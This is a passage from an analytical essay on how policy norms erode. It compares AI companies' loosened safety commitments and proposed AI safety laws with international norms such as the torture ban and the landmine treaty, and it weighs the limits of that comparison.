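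AI companies' promises show a similar pattern. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause and Google's 2018 list of forbidden uses were unusually specific, and both companies replaced them with vaguer language as competition grew. The loosely worded Seoul commitments formally remain in place. These examples fit the theory, but they are also easy to find, because deleting a specific promise leaves an obvious gap, while a vague promise can stop constraining a company without anyone noticing.

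Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms* (2022) defends vagueness in norms. During Colombia's peace process, negotiators had to reconcile punishing atrocities with ending a war. The norm against impunity was flexible enough for the government and the International Criminal Court to find a balance. A rule requiring a fixed prison sentence for every crime might have forced them to give up either the norm or the peace. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue, by contrast, that if nobody can tell what a norm requires, nobody can recognize a violation or criticize it.

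A safety law can state exactly who must report what and by when, while leaving the technical definition of a dangerous ability open to revision. California's law does roughly this but leaves the revising to each developer, whereas the House draft of June 2026 would have let federal officials set a minimum standard. A company with a good technical objection could then ask for a better standard, making its complaint a dispute over how the law is applied. Officials could also weaken the standard after an election, so revisions would need public notice and a written justification.

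### How far to trust the comparison

Five cases are too few to support eight firm conclusions, because almost any outcome would fit some combination of factors. Anyone rating the cases also already knows how they ended, and may call a norm's supporters strong because the norm survived. A fairer test would have the cases rated by people who knew only what was public before each decision, then compare their predictions with the results.

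The cases are also famous ones. Scholars and journalists write about norms that came under dramatic attack, and seldom about those that faced a weak challenge or faded without open conflict. PRIF's project has a similar limitation because it deliberately compared highly disputed norms with collapsed ones. To estimate how often a warning sign is a false alarm, researchers would have to select a group of new norms and follow all of them, including those that attract little attention.

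Differences in age also make these norms harder to compare. Older norms have had time to acquire laws, trained professionals and loyal supporters, and the weakest norms of the same generation may already have disappeared. The torture ban's resilience could come from any of these protections or simply from having survived so long. Age alone does not determine the outcome, since the two African courts were both young and only one kept its powers, while the landmine ban was more than 25 years old when states began to leave it. But most AI safety norms are younger than any of these were when opponents challenged them, so they provide little evidence yet about which protections work.

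How strong a norm appears also depends on how its strength is measured. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* notes that different approaches have often produced competing conclusions. The torture ban looks weak when measured by compliance but strong when measured by public endorsement, and the same could easily be true of AI safety frameworks.

Finally, companies differ from countries in ways that limit the comparison with treaties. A chief executive can change a policy without a vote in parliament, and new owners can replace the chief executive. Companies can also go bankrupt or merge, and a handful of them build nearly all the strongest models, so one defection matters more than most treaty exits do. But governments can fine companies and take them to court, which no one can reliably do to Turkey or Russia. The evidence from treaties is therefore a better guide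 to what might happen to voluntary promises than to state laws, for which the history of American business regulation would be a closer match.
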